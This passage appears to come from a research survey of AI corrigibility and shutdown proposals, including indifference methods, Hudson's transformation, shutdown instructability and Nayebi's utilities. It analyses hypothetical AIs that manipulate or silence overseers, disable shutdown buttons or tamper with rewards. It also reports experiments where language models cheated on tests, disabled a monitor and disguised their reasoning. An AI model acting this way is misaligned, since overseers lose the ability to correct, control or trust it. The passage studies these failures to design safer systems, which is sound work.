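In both cases, nobody's actions affect whether the button is pressed, so the AI has no reason to press it or guard it. The AI does have a reason to gather resources beforehand and put off important decisions, because it will soon learn which of its two goals to pursue. Taylor then points out two ways such an AI would misbehave.

The AI can accept bad bets because, in the cases it cares about, whether the button goes down is unrelated to whether anyone wanted to press it. Suppose a bookmaker pays the AI 2 if the button's position and the humans' intention disagree, and takes 1 if they agree. If the AI gives its two rare cases equal weight and values money in both, it expects a profit of ½(2) − ½(1) = 0.5. But the button nearly always does what people want, so the AI nearly always loses 1.

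**Preventing resistance.** If people try to press the button and it doesn't go down, they will probably try something else, such as bombs, which is Taylor's example. The AI is planning for exactly this situation, and bombs would interfere with its normal task. It therefore prefers a policy that keeps people from using bombs, for instance through psychological manipulation. One could tell everybody in advance not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor calls this brittle and unrealistic.

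The second problem seems more serious than the bets because it gives the AI a positive reason to manipulate people. In Example 25, that reason came from a separate reward.

Obedience doesn't rule it out either, since the AI still shuts down whenever the button actually goes down. But the AI has weakened the fallback people would need if the button broke.

Taylor attributed both problems to the AI ignoring nearly all of the actual probability, which gives it strange beliefs about how the button relates to what people want and do. She thought it would be better to avoid such counterfactuals altogether, but was quite unsure whether any indifference method could.

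### Rewarding the AI as though it had refused

Hudson's corrigibility transformation turns nearly any goal into a version that accepts updates, including shutdown. Hudson uses a Markov decision process, in which the agent moves from state to state by choosing actions, and treats the agent's goal as part of the state. An update is therefore an ordinary event that the agent can foresee.

A goal G is corrigible in Hudson's sense if guaranteeing that G survives updates sent through designated channels never changes which actions are optimal, whichever set of future states the guarantee covers. The condition therefore covers every set of states where updates might fail to take effect, but it treats the people who send the updates as a fixed part of the environment.

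To construct such a goal, Hudson first makes the agent short-sighted. The agent receives its whole reward for an action as soon as it chooses that action, and the reward equals the long-run value the action would have under G. This change alone does not remove the incentive to protect G from updates, because actions that do so still have a high long-run value.

The agent therefore also gets the option of refusing updates without penalty, so it has no reason to sacrifice value to block them. Each action now has two versions, one that accepts any update sent while the agent carries it out and one that refuses. The central trick is to give the agent the value of the *refusing* version whichever version it picks, plus a small bonus δ if it picks the accepting one.

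Hudson illustrates this with an agent that has to reach a target and may receive a shutdown signal on the way. It can go straight to the target, or first detour to press a button that disables the signal. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1, the signal comes half the time and δ is 1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| go straight, refuse | 10 | 10 |
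| go straight, accept | 5 | 11 |
| press the button, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| press the button, accept | 9 | 10 |

The original agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If its designers forbid refusal, it presses the button, because doing so yields 9 rather than 5. After the transformation, the agent goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked.

Theorem 3.1 covers every "basic" goal, meaning one that assigns no intrinsic value to the agent's having a particular goal. For any such goal G, the transformed goal is corrigible, and the new agent can take the same underlying actions as the old one and does equally well by the standard of G until the first update signal arrives.

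This second half requires, roughly, that two agents taking the same action bring about the same results even if their goals differ. Hudson expects real violations of this condition to favour the corrigible agent, because people will be more willing to cooperate with it. That sounds plausible if people can tell which agent they are dealing with.

The transformation gives the bonus for accepting in every state, whatever the overseer's policy is. But accepting is a choice like D2, and it doesn't guarantee the shutdown event S. On the building site, the AI's reward would be 10 + δ for machines without a stop command and 9 + δ for machines with one, so it would leave out the stop command and then accept its own shutdown.

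Hudson's extension for subagents also gives the agent the option of refusing updates to them, and penalises any action that creates an incorrigible agent by more than the agent could gain. This assumes someone can list those actions. Hudson does not fully define them, but suggests that training a neural network on an incorrigible goal could serve as an approximation for now. Causal indifference needs no such list, because it penalises whatever is still running after do(H=0), but it needs a model in which S is correct.

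The approach also depends heavily on the agent losing nothing by refusing. Hudson notes that blocking an update must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, because otherwise it has no reason to prefer refusing to blocking. Suppose staff would respond to a refused shutdown signal by unplugging the agent. Going straight and refusing is then worth only 5, so going straight and accepting earns 6, while pressing the button and accepting still earns 10, and the transformed agent presses the button. Its goal still meets Hudson's definition, since unplugging the agent isn't an update through a designated channel. This is similar to Taylor's problem with the bombs. To avoid it, the agent would have to predict what happens in a world where people tolerate being refused.

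### Gridworlds and language models

Hudson tested the transformation in two small grid environments and with language models. In the first grid environment, the agent had to cross two tiles, each of which would shut it down with 90% probability unless it had pressed the matching button. Only one tile was a designated channel, so the agent was supposed to disable only the other. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times.

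With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, about as often as the signal came. A standard agent did so in 6% of runs. An agent that couldn't refuse never accepted shutdown, and in 62.5% of runs it pressed the button for the designated tile. When no designated signal could arrive, the transformed agent always reached its target.

The comparison with the other agents is complicated because their low scores reflect how they learned as well as what they were rewarded for. One of these agents received 128 for accepting shutdown and only 32 for reaching the target, so accepting was its best option, yet it accepted in 9% of runs and refused in 75%. All the agents had started by practising routes on which they refused every shutdown, and this one apparently hadn't unlearned that behaviour.

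The second environment contained ripe and unripe fruit, and the agent got the same reward for picking either. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it would probably receive an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted updates in 95% to 98% of cases, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5% for the standard agent. An agent that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit, picking 0.33 pieces per run where fruit was plentiful, compared with 7.82 for the standard agent. A large reward for being updated worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful (96%) but less well when it was scarce (74%). Agents trained this way often walked past ripe fruit to look for an update.

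For the language models, Hudson used 64 coding tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. The prompt told the models to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and block the code if it detected cheating. Some prompts also offered a command that switched the monitor off. The table gives averages for three models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo.

| Prompt | Cheated | Disabled the monitor | Disguised their reasoning |
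|---|---|---|---|
| pass the tests without getting caught | 91.7% | not possible | 16.2% |
| the same, with the command available | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| transformed goal, with the command available | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

GLM-5-Turbo always disabled the monitor when it could, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in 33% of tasks, often because it refused the request. Nearly all the disguised reasoning came from Kimi-K2.5. None of it worked, and the monitor caught almost every attempt to cheat.

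It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the transformation. The transformed goal was for the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the fall from 73% to 1% may just show that they follow instructions. A prompt with the original goal and a plain ban on disabling the monitor would have been a useful comparison. Instruction-following explains the fall in disguised reasoning less easily, because all three prompts mentioned that obfuscating their thinking could help the models avoid detection, and the transformed goal didn't forbid it. But the transformed goal also drops the words about not getting caught, which had given the models a further reason to hide their reasoning. Hudson suggests applying the transformation in training, where its effect might be more robust, and leaves this to future experiments.

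### Incentives and side effects

An agent that fully optimises a transformed goal has no reason to sacrifice anything to avoid updates, provided it really can refuse them without loss. Hudson also proves that it has no reason to tamper with its own goal, since it has already received its reward by the time an action takes effect. These results concern the agent's incentives. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may still do a lot of damage before anyone asks it to stop, or prevent a shutdown by accident while pursuing something else.

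Example 25 is a case of the second kind. Suppose we apply the transformation to the reward R₁ = γD1 + S. If the AI refuses to shut down, it gets γ + 1 if it has manipulated its overseer and 1 if it hasn't. The bonus for accepting is the same in both cases. So the AI manipulates the overseer, accepts every request that still gets through, and leaves the human with −1/4, as under the two indifference methods.

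Hudson answers that the transformation ensures obedience, while the goal it is applied to can provide vigilance and caution. For this AI, that would be a goal that penalizes manipulation by more than γ.

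## Manipulating which overseer policy comes about

To penalise manipulation, a designer has to say which kinds of influence on the overseer count as manipulation. The chatbot example skips this step by labelling some opening moves as manipulative. A real AI that talks to its overseer will affect the overseer's requests in many ways, and the overseer would welcome some of them.

An AI can influence a request without changing the overseer's policy, by choosing what the overseer sees. A chatbot does this if it never mentions the time to a user who has lost track of it. The user's policy is unchanged, because they would still leave if they knew how late it was.

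The AI can also change the policy itself, so that the overseer would respond differently to the same observations. It might persuade a user that switching off a chatbot is cruel, or condition the user by responding coldly whenever they try to leave. It might also replace the overseer. For example, an AI that advises a firm on promotions might recommend the more lenient of two managers for the job of supervising it.

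### Making the overseer's policy a variable

In Carey and Everitt's model, the overseer policy is a fixed part of the environment. The AI can change the policy if G, the overseer's policy at the time of the request, depends partly on the AI's first decision, D1. The request is then H = G(L, D1).

For a single request, letting G depend on D1 doesn't change the calculation, because we can fold that dependence into a larger function from L and D1 to H, which is again a fixed overseer policy. The silenced user, who "requests" 1 whatever L is, could equally be someone without a working microphone or someone who has come to believe that nobody should ever switch off a chatbot.

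These two users differ on the following day. Suppose L takes a new random value each day, and a second chatbot, which follows respect-obey, replaces the first after one day. Both users average 0 on the first day. On the second day, the user who has their microphone back asks for L and averages 1/2. The converted user still never asks for shutdown, and averages 0 with this chatbot and every well-behaved chatbot after it.

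### Obeying every overseer and choosing among them

Once the AI can affect G, "every overseer policy" is ambiguous. It could mean every policy the overseer might have before the AI acts, or every policy they might have when they make the request.

The first reading is almost useless if the AI is persuasive enough. For example, silence-ignore keeps running whatever the user requests. If its opening move turns every user into one who never asks for shutdown, it never has a shutdown request to defy. P(S≠0, H=0) is then 0 for all 64 starting policies, even though the chatbot would have ignored a shutdown request from any of these users.

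On the second reading, one sets G directly, overriding anything the AI has done to it. Silence-ignore then fails because it keeps running with a user who always asks it to stop. The strongest obedience condition for AIs that can read their overseer's policy uses this reading. It requires that P(S=0 | do(G=g), do(H=0)) = 1 for every g.

Silence-obey passes even that condition. It would shut down for any user who asked, and it sees to it that the actual user doesn't ask. The condition covers how the AI treats each overseer, but not which overseer it brings about. This is easy to see if one writes the human's expected utility as an average over overseer policies:

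E[U] = Σ_g P(G=g | D1) · E[U | G=g, D1].

A condition on how the AI treats each g can affect the expectations on the right, but it doesn't limit the weights P(G=g | D1), which the AI influences through D1.

In the table below, the chatbot makes one of four opening moves and then does what the user asks. The last move, which is new, frightens the user into always asking for shutdown.

| Opening move, then obeys | Request if L=1 / if L=0 | Share of time running | User's expected utility | Ensures vigilance? |
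|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the user alone | 1 / 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes |
| inverts the request | 0 / 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | no |
| makes the user never ask for shutdown | 1 / 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| makes the user always ask for shutdown | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

All four policies obey every possible user. But if developers train the chatbot to maximise conversation time and also make it perfectly obedient, it will choose the third move, because no other obedient policy keeps it running all the time.

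The requirement to honour requests itself gives the chatbot a reason to control them. If it were free to ignore a request to stop, it could keep talking anyway and would gain nothing by silencing its user.

### What vigilance lets through

Ensured vigilance rules out the third move because it concerns the request the user actually makes, regardless of whether the AI influenced that request by hiding something or by converting the user.

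But vigilance only involves comparing the AI's future behavior with shutdown, so a human can be vigilant and still be manipulated if the AI does enough good to outweigh the harm. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer but also manipulates a human into giving it more computing power. Suppose the cure is worth 100 to the human, losing control over the computing power is worth −30, and both happen only if the AI keeps running. Running is then worth 70 and shutdown 0, so the human is vigilant without ever asking for shutdown. If the AI is also obedient, it is shutdown instructable, even though curing cancer without the manipulation would have been worth 100.

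In this example, the manipulation could do up to 100 units of harm before vigilance required a request. The better an AI is at its job, the more manipulation the definition allows. Comparing the AI with an honest version of itself would be stricter, but would require specifying what the honest version would do.

The timing of the harm also matters. If the AI has already taken the computing power at D1 and the human can't get it back, the loss of 30 occurs whether or not the AI shuts down, so it cancels out of the comparison that defines vigilance. The loss still counts toward caution, since E[U_{S=0}] is now −30, but the AI passes that test too if it also did something worth 30 at D1.

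Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown-instructable AI may influence the human's mood, preferences, and instructions about anything other than shutdown. Influence on preferences is the most awkward of these. Suppose an opening move makes every user enjoy the conversation, so that L=1 always. The user then always asks the chatbot to continue and gets +1, twice the average under respect-obey, and the policy is shutdown instructable. A user who had been about to leave might have considered this the worst kind of manipulation. Whether it counts as harmful in the model depends on whether U measures what the user wanted before the opening move or after it, and the definition leaves that choice to whoever specifies U.

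An AI may even manipulate the human into being vigilant, as long as its other acts make up for any harm this causes. The fourth row of the table is a crude example of this, since a user who always asks for shutdown counts as vigilant.

### Forbidding any effect on the policy

A stricter remedy would forbid the AI from affecting G at all, so that P(G=g | do(D1=d)) would be the same for every opening move d. This rules out persuasion, conditioning and choosing a lenient manager, without anyone having to judge which of them are harmful.

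The rule also forbids teaching the overseer. Suppose the AI's logs show which cases are bad in the earlier plan, which is worth +1 nine times out of ten and −5 otherwise, but the overseer can't read them. If the AI explains the logs, the overseer starts asking for shutdown in the bad cases, and the average rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The rule forbids this explanation because the overseer now responds differently to the same logs, which means the AI has changed their policy.

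The explanation could be treated as just another observation, one the overseer already had a policy for responding to. Teaching would then not count as manipulating which policy comes about, but neither would propaganda. An overseer who gives in to a lecture on the cruelty of off switches has also observed something and responded according to a policy they already had.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study a closely related problem. Their agent learns its reward function, for instance by asking people, while it is already trying to maximise that function. It may therefore try to steer the lesson towards rewards that are easy to get. They define two properties that a learning process might have:

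- it is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it;
- it is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the expected reward function.

More exactly, let P(R | h, ρ) be the probability that the process ρ assigns to reward function R after the complete history h, and let ξ be the agent's prior over environments μ. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η, which assigns reward functions to environments, gives

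P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ) for every R and h.

A reward-learning process is unriggable if, from any point in the interaction, the agent's choice of policy does not change the average of the reward functions it might end up with. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as their goal. Success as a banker brings a reward of 10, and success as a doctor brings 1.

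| What the child expects of the parents | Learning process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| they agree, on either career with equal probability | uninfluenceable | reveals the answer |
| they answer independently, each career equally likely | unriggable but influenceable | can change the answer, but not the odds |
| the mother will say banker, the father doctor | riggable | settles the answer |

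In the riggable case, the child will even give up some reward to get the answer it prefers. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career the child ends up with, the child still asks her and gets 9, because asking the father leads to a reward of only 1. Yet asking the father would have been better by both the banker's standard and the doctor's.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid in which they could visit either parent, the money or a stethoscope. One agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", and it never asked. Until it asked, it gave equal weight to both careers, so it valued going straight for the money at 4.9. The agent got −0.1 by the standard its parents would have given it, when it could have got 0.9. Avoiding the parents in this way is much like silencing an overseer whose request the agent can foresee.

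These properties can be applied to shutdown by replacing the reward function with the overseer's policy. Unriggability then means that the AI can't change the average policy, which is the probability of a shutdown request in each situation. Making the user never request shutdown violates this.

Inverting requests may not change the average, as another of their examples suggests. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin flip decides which side it plays. By default it gets a reward if its own side wins, but before the flip it can switch to getting the reward if the other side wins. With or without the switch, the agent is equally likely to end up wanting White or Black to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, if half of all overseers are strict and half are lenient, an AI could make every strict one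 lenient and every lenient one strict without changing the average.

They prove that every unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable process over a larger set of environments, and so leads to the same optimal behaviour. This doesn't make unriggability safer, because the matching process may learn rewards nobody intended. In the example of the child whose parents answer independently, if both parents would say "banker", the matching process can learn a reward equal to one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

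Uninfluenceability rules out swapping strict and lenient overseers, but both properties rule out the AI teaching its overseer. For example, once the AI has explained its logs, the probability that the overseer requests a shutdown when the logs look bad rises from 0 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if humans can modify it while it runs, and that avoiding this requires settling a great deal in advance. An overseer would have to decide in advance how to respond to everything the AI might do, and could learn nothing from working with it.

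They do have a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function an envelope will contain in an hour can put its own reward function in the envelope. If it is instead told to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained had nobody turned the agent on, it gains nothing by changing the contents. An AI could similarly follow the request its overseer would have made if the AI had left them alone.

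Silencing the overseer would then be pointless. But if the overseer had since learned to read the logs and asked for shutdown, the AI would ignore the request and follow their earlier self, who never asked for it. The AI would no longer be obedient. It could instead shut down if either the real overseer or the hypothetical one asked. That would restore obedience, but the AI would have to work out what the hypothetical overseer wanted, and a chatbot that has silenced its user has destroyed its only evidence of that.

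### Motives and side effects

Indifference methods change the AI's reasons for exerting influence. Carey distinguishes two kinds of incentive that an agent can have with respect to a variable. The agent has an instrumental control incentive if influencing the variable is a way of getting more utility. An impact incentive also covers influence that is only a side effect of pursuing utility in another way.

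Causal indifference removes the instrumental control incentive on the request because it sets H by intervention, so G doesn't affect which request the AI plans for. The AI can still affect the overseer for other reasons, as in Example 25, where it manipulated its overseer for a small separate reward.

With G in the model, the AI can also have motives that an intervention on H doesn't affect. A user who comes to believe that switching off chatbots is wrong may also rate this chatbot highly and recommend it to friends. If the ratings feed into the chatbot's reward, changing G increases that reward whatever the request is. The chatbot then has an instrumental reason, unrelated to shutdown, to persuade its user of this view.

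Carey also mentions that if another party observes an agent's policy and responds strategically, the two policies may influence each other through pathways that the causal graph doesn't show. An incentive that looks impossible in a single-agent model may then exist. For example, a company might read evaluation results before deciding how closely to supervise a model. The model's policy would then affect G before the model made any decision at D1, so checking only for an arrow from D1 to G would miss this influence.

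### How much the overseer can still change

Turner, who proposed non-obstruction, has also suggested measuring how much a human can still change an AI's policy. In his model, a human and an AI each have a policy, and a fixed rule that neither controls determines how their actions modify both policies. The measure at time t, looking ahead to a later time n, is

max over p of I(π^H_t ; π^AI_n | s_t, π^AI_t).

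Here π^H_t is the human's present policy, π^AI_n is the AI's policy at the later time, and s_t is the present state. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one learns about the AI's policy by knowing the human's. The maximum is over all probability distributions p on the policies that the human can think of and carry out.

Suppose the human plans to give the AI either policy A or policy B. If the AI ends up with whichever policy the human planned, the measure is 1 bit. If the AI disables the terminal that people use to reprogram it, the measure is 0. It is also 0 if the AI first converts everyone to plan A, because its later policy then doesn't depend on what the human originally planned. If the conversion works on only half of those who planned B, the measure is about 0.32 bits.

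The measure can therefore detect a change to the overseer's policy that a test of obedience would miss. It compares the AI after it has influenced the human with the human before that influence, rather than with whichever overseer the AI has produced.

Turner doesn't present this as a solution, and he thinks it would be unsafe to have a capable AI optimise the measure. His own counterexamples show why:

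- An AI that always adopts the opposite of the policy people specify scores the full 1 bit, since one can still tell from its policy what they asked for.
- The measure ignores what it costs people to correct the AI, so an AI that kills the human just before making the change they asked for also scores highly.
- If people can make only a few of the possible changes, the AI may steer them towards changes that apply in situations which will never arise.

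Another difficulty is that the maximum over distributions makes the measure depend on policies people could adopt, however unlikely they are to adopt them. Turner accepts this for persuasion, which he thinks needn't lower the score, because a determined person could ignore it. But if "off" counts as one of the policies the AI might end up with, silence-obey scores 1 bit, the same as respect-obey, because the possible users include one who asks for shutdown whatever the chatbot does and one who never asks. The actual user will fall silent, but that doesn't change the score. The measure therefore misses this manipulation, much as a condition that covers every overseer does.

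### Acting alike whatever one wants

Turner also gives an informal test for manipulation. If someone asks an AI for help buying shoes and would have ended up with blue ones whatever their taste, the AI has probably manipulated them. Someone who gets honest advice will still buy red shoes if they like red.

By this test, silencing a user is manipulation, because the request is 1 whether or not the chatbot is welcome, and so is frightening the user into always asking for shutdown. Inverting the request isn't manipulation, because the request still depends on what the user wants, though in reverse. The test can also be too strict. A truthful fire warning would count as manipulation, because everybody leaves the building whatever they had planned to do, but few people would call it manipulative.

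The inequality in the definition of non-obstruction handles these last two cases better because it depends on how well people do by their own goals. The fire warning leaves nearly everyone better off. Inverting the request leaves the chatbot's user with −1/2, when they would have had 0 without the chatbot.

The inequality also holds each person's goal fixed, even if the AI changes what they want. If someone wanted an evening without the chatbot and the chatbot makes them enjoy talking to it, the outcome is bad by their original goal. Non-obstruction counts this against the AI, whereas vigilance can count it purely as a gain.

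The cancer cure case passes the non-obstruction test more easily, because anyone who values the cure at 100 and the lost computing power at 30 is still better off with the AI on. The AI does obstruct people who value control of the computing power more than the cure, so applying the test to a wider set of goals leaves less room for manipulation. But to avoid obstructing any of these people, the AI would need to know which kinds of persuasion would help each of them and which would exploit them. Non-obstruction therefore doesn't give developers a definition of manipulation they could use before knowing what people value.

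### Causing a shutdown request

An AI that wants to be off has reason to influence its overseer to shut it down. Like Soares and colleagues, the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked in 2024 for agents that do not try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a press.

A theorem by Thornley, which Thorstad discusses at length, applies equally to both kinds of influence. An agent can try to prevent a press of the shutdown button, leave the button alone, or try to cause a press, and these options give a low, middling and high probability of shutdown, respectively. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent, one of which is that it doesn't care about interfering with the button as such. These imply that an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably prevent the press, and one that expects to do better by being off will reliably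 cause it.

For example, suppose the probability of shutdown is 0.1 if the agent prevents the button from being pressed, 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, and 0.9 if it presses the button. Suppose also that staying on is worth 10.

| Value of being shut down | Prevent | Leave alone | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.6 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 10.2 | 11 | 11.8 |

Only the agent that is exactly indifferent to shutdown has no reason to interfere.

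Thorstad replies that an agent should treat a human's request for shutdown as evidence, and take more seriously the possibility that carrying on would be catastrophic. He expects that many agents would then prefer to be shut down, which he finds reassuring. But by Thornley's theorem, an agent that prefers shutdown will press the button itself, which a strict ban on causing presses forbids. Since the human has already asked for shutdown, pressing the button looks like compliance, so a ban that covers this case seems too broad.

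The case for some kind of ban is clearer when an agent wants from the start to be off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses deliberately giving an AI this goal as a failsafe. The AI works in a weak sandbox (a restricted computing environment) inside a much stronger one, with a shutdown button between the two. It pursues a secondary goal, such as being helpful, unless it becomes capable enough to escape the weak sandbox, in which case it presses the button.

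Conitzer's scheme includes a precaution against manipulation. The designers could add puzzles about what other people are thinking, and let the AI out of the inner sandbox if it solves them. If the puzzles are easier than manipulating the people the AI talks to, an AI that can manipulate those people will have switched itself off first.

If the designers misjudge the puzzles, however, the AI may find that the easiest way to get shut down is to influence its overseers. Conitzer notes that an AI that can only send text messages might still persuade someone to alter its computing environment. It might also behave alarmingly until somebody stopped it. He lists worse possibilities, such as an AI that destroys the world to be off, or one that first creates other powerful systems to make sure it has really shut down. People might also come to depend on an AI that couldn't yet shut itself down, and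 then lose it when it found a way.

Shutdown instructability rules out some of these cases through its caution requirement. If an AI does 4 units of damage to alarm its overseer, the damage remains after shutdown, so E[U_{S=0}] = −4 and the AI fails. It also fails if people depend on it so heavily that shutdown leaves them below the neutral level on average. The chatbot that only frightens its user passes, because it is obedient, its user is always vigilant and shutdown is worth 0. The user loses only the 1/2 they would have gained under respect-obey.

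That loss may be acceptable for a single request, but repeated false alarms can change the overseer's policy. An overseer whose AI has scared them into three needless shutdowns may stop trusting alarms and fail to request a fourth shutdown when they need it. So even an AI that wanted to keep running could have a reason to provoke a few shutdown requests early on.

An AI can cause a shutdown request by truthfully reporting that its plan is dangerous or by inventing the danger. Thornley's condition, as Thorstad quotes it, forbids both if the AI is trying to cause the request, while Thorstad's own conditions forbid neither. Soares and colleagues' informal ban on deceiving the programmers would forbid only the invented report, but Thorstad excludes deception from his version of the problem.

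## Whether any agent can meet these conditions, and how it could be verified

An AI that always shuts down can meet all three conditions of shutdown instructability, whoever oversees it, as long as it has a first decision after which it can stop without causing harm. So the conditions don't contradict one another. It is harder to find a useful AI that meets them, or to check that a given AI does.

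### One clause at a time

An agent can be obedient whenever some first decision keeps shutdown possible. The AI that runs a building site can make such a decision by including a stop command in the machinery's software. It doesn't need to receive the shutdown request, since it can stop either way. But if every available design has a switch that sticks once in a thousand runs, no policy is obedient, because the definition requires shutdown with probability 1.

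Vigilance also depends on the overseer. If an AI always shuts down, no request is ever necessary, so even an overseer who never makes one counts as vigilant. For vigilance to hold with an AI that sometimes runs, the AI has to do at least as well for the human as shutdown would in every situation where its particular overseer wouldn't ask it to stop.

Whether an AI is cautious depends on where the neutral level lies. If zero is what people would have had without the AI, an AI that does nothing and then shuts down is usually cautious. But suppose zero means good health. The earlier patient is at −5 without treatment, and the AI can help only while it runs, so no policy is cautious. Carey and Everitt remark that a cautious AI that always shuts down is beneficial, but this doesn't apply to the patient's case, where an AI that always shuts down leaves the patient at −5.

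An agent can sometimes satisfy each clause of a corrigibility definition separately but not all of them together. Suppose an AI runs a hospital's ventilators, and a backup system takes over if the AI stops. The stop command occasionally fails while the backup is connected. Disconnecting the backup makes the command reliable, but then the ventilators stop along with the AI. The AI therefore cannot satisfy both a clause requiring it to always obey the stop command and one requiring it to avoid harm when it stops.

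### No worse than shutdown for everybody

Suppose we required the AI to leave the human no worse off than shutdown for *every* pair of overseer policy and utility function. Only an AI that shuts down whatever the request could meet this requirement. Carey and Everitt don't state this result, but it follows from their definitions:

1. Take an overseer who never asks for shutdown and whose utility is −1 if the AI runs and 0 if it is off. A forced shutdown is worth 0 to them, and the AI is worth −P(S≠0). The AI is therefore worse than shutdown unless P(S≠0) = 0, so it must shut down even though this overseer never asks.
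2. Give the same utility function to an overseer who always asks for shutdown. Again P(S≠0) must be 0, so the AI must also shut down when asked.
3. In any given run, every other overseer makes one of these two requests. By consistency, the AI is off with every overseer, except in runs with total probability zero.

An AI that is always off gives everyone the same outcome as a forced shutdown, so it passes. Three of the chatbot's twelve policies qualify, one for each opening move, and all three shut down regardless of the request. Silence-disobey doesn't qualify because it would run for somebody who asked it to stop, even though it is always off with its actual user.

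The derivation assumes the AI can't observe which pair it faces. An AI that could read people's utility functions might run for people who want it to and switch itself off for the rest.

Step 2 requires only obedience, but Step 1 rules out every useful AI because it involves a person who suffers whenever the AI runs and never says so. This is why Theorem 14 covers only vigilance-preserving pairs. If the original overseer is vigilant, that restriction excludes this person for any AI that would run for them, but not for an AI that is always off, since that AI never makes them suffer.

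### Constrained optimisation

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that takes any reward function R and returns the policy with the highest E[R] among those that satisfy the three conditions. If at least one policy satisfies them, the returned policy is shutdown-instructable by definition (Proposition 19).

Suppose R rewards the chatbot for the time it spends running. With the original user, four of the twelve policies satisfy the constraints: respect-obey and the three that always shut down. Respect-obey runs half the time and the others never do, so the algorithm picks respect-obey. Silence-obey would run all the time, but the vigilance constraint excludes it. Under causal indifference, respect-obey tied with invert-obey and silence-obey, so a small bonus for manipulation could have led to one of those two being chosen instead.

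If the chatbot gets a bonus of more than 1/2 for inverting the user's request, its best permitted policy is to invert the request and then shut down regardless of what the user says. The constraints allow this because a chatbot that is off does no harm in this model.

The constraints are hard to compute because vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt point out that if designers had U, they could build an AI that maximises it, and instructions would be unnecessary or at least much less useful. Corrigibility was also meant to protect people from errors in the AI's utility function, and an algorithm that needs the correct function as an input doesn't provide that protection.

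The objection is right, though checking the constraints requires somewhat less than knowing U. Vigilance requires knowing whether each policy is better or worse than shutdown in each situation, and caution requires knowing whether shutdown is at least neutral on average. Neither requires ranking all the policies that are better than shutdown. For example, someone could know that an AI that cures cancer and grabs computing power is better than no AI, even if they don't know how much the computing power matters.

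But an error in this smaller amount of information can still be serious. If designers mistake a harmful plan for a harmless one, the algorithm will count an overseer who doesn't stop the plan as vigilant. Only the obedience constraint is unaffected by such errors, because it doesn't include U.

Carey and Everitt suggest ways to approximate these conditions. For vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the overseer, developers could train the AI to describe its plans' consequences, and interpretability tools could help detect lies. For caution, developers could penalise large or irreversible effects, which doesn't require knowing exactly what people value. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because ensuring vigilance with probability 1 is a strict requirement.

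### Nayebi's five utilities

Nayebi tries to secure the AI's side of the bargain without using the human's true utility function. He starts with a negative result (Proposition 1) about agents that maximise the expected sum of a single reward. The environments it covers contain three special elements:

- an off action, after which the reward is 0 forever;
- a tampering action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the best ordinary reward;
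- catastrophic states, which people consider bad but to which the reward function assigns positive values.

According to the proposition, no single reward function makes an agent meet all five Soares criteria in every such environment. If staying on has any positive value, the agent won't choose the off action. It will also tamper if it can. Suppose the best ordinary reward is 1 per step, the tampered reward is 3, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Tampering is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while honest work is worth at most 10. If the agent can reach a large reward only by passing through a catastrophic state, it will do so.

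The tampering argument assumes that the agent values whatever reward it will receive after tampering. An agent that judged the future by its present reward function might see no benefit in tampering.

Nayebi's alternative has five utilities, with the most important first.

| Utility | Value |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the human's answer, −1 for acting without it or shutting itself off |
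| Switch access | minus any change in the predicted probability that the off switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the AI tells the human is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | minus the average change in a list of other quantities, such as whether the power supply survives |
| Task | how useful the outcome is, between −B and B |

The AI maximises the weighted sum α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, where the weights decrease from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy

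α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅, α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅ and α₄ > (2B/c)α₅.

Here c is the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero. If B = 1 and c = ½, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 work.

A weighted sum is still a single number, so having five utilities doesn't by itself avoid the negative result. In a workshop version published in 2026, Nayebi argues that the gaps between the weights avoid it, because they make the safety terms dominate the task. But this agent would still have an incentive to take a tampering action that yielded more than twice the whole sum. His theorems exclude such an action by assuming that each utility is bounded.

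### Waiting for any human

Nayebi proves that the AI always waits (part of Theorem 1) by taking a policy that sometimes acts without waiting, or shuts itself off, and changing each such move to waiting. With the weights above, the deference term rises by 2 × 10 = 20. At worst, the AI loses 12 on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on the task, for a total of 19. Waiting therefore gains at least 1 each time, so a policy that doesn't always wait can't be optimal.

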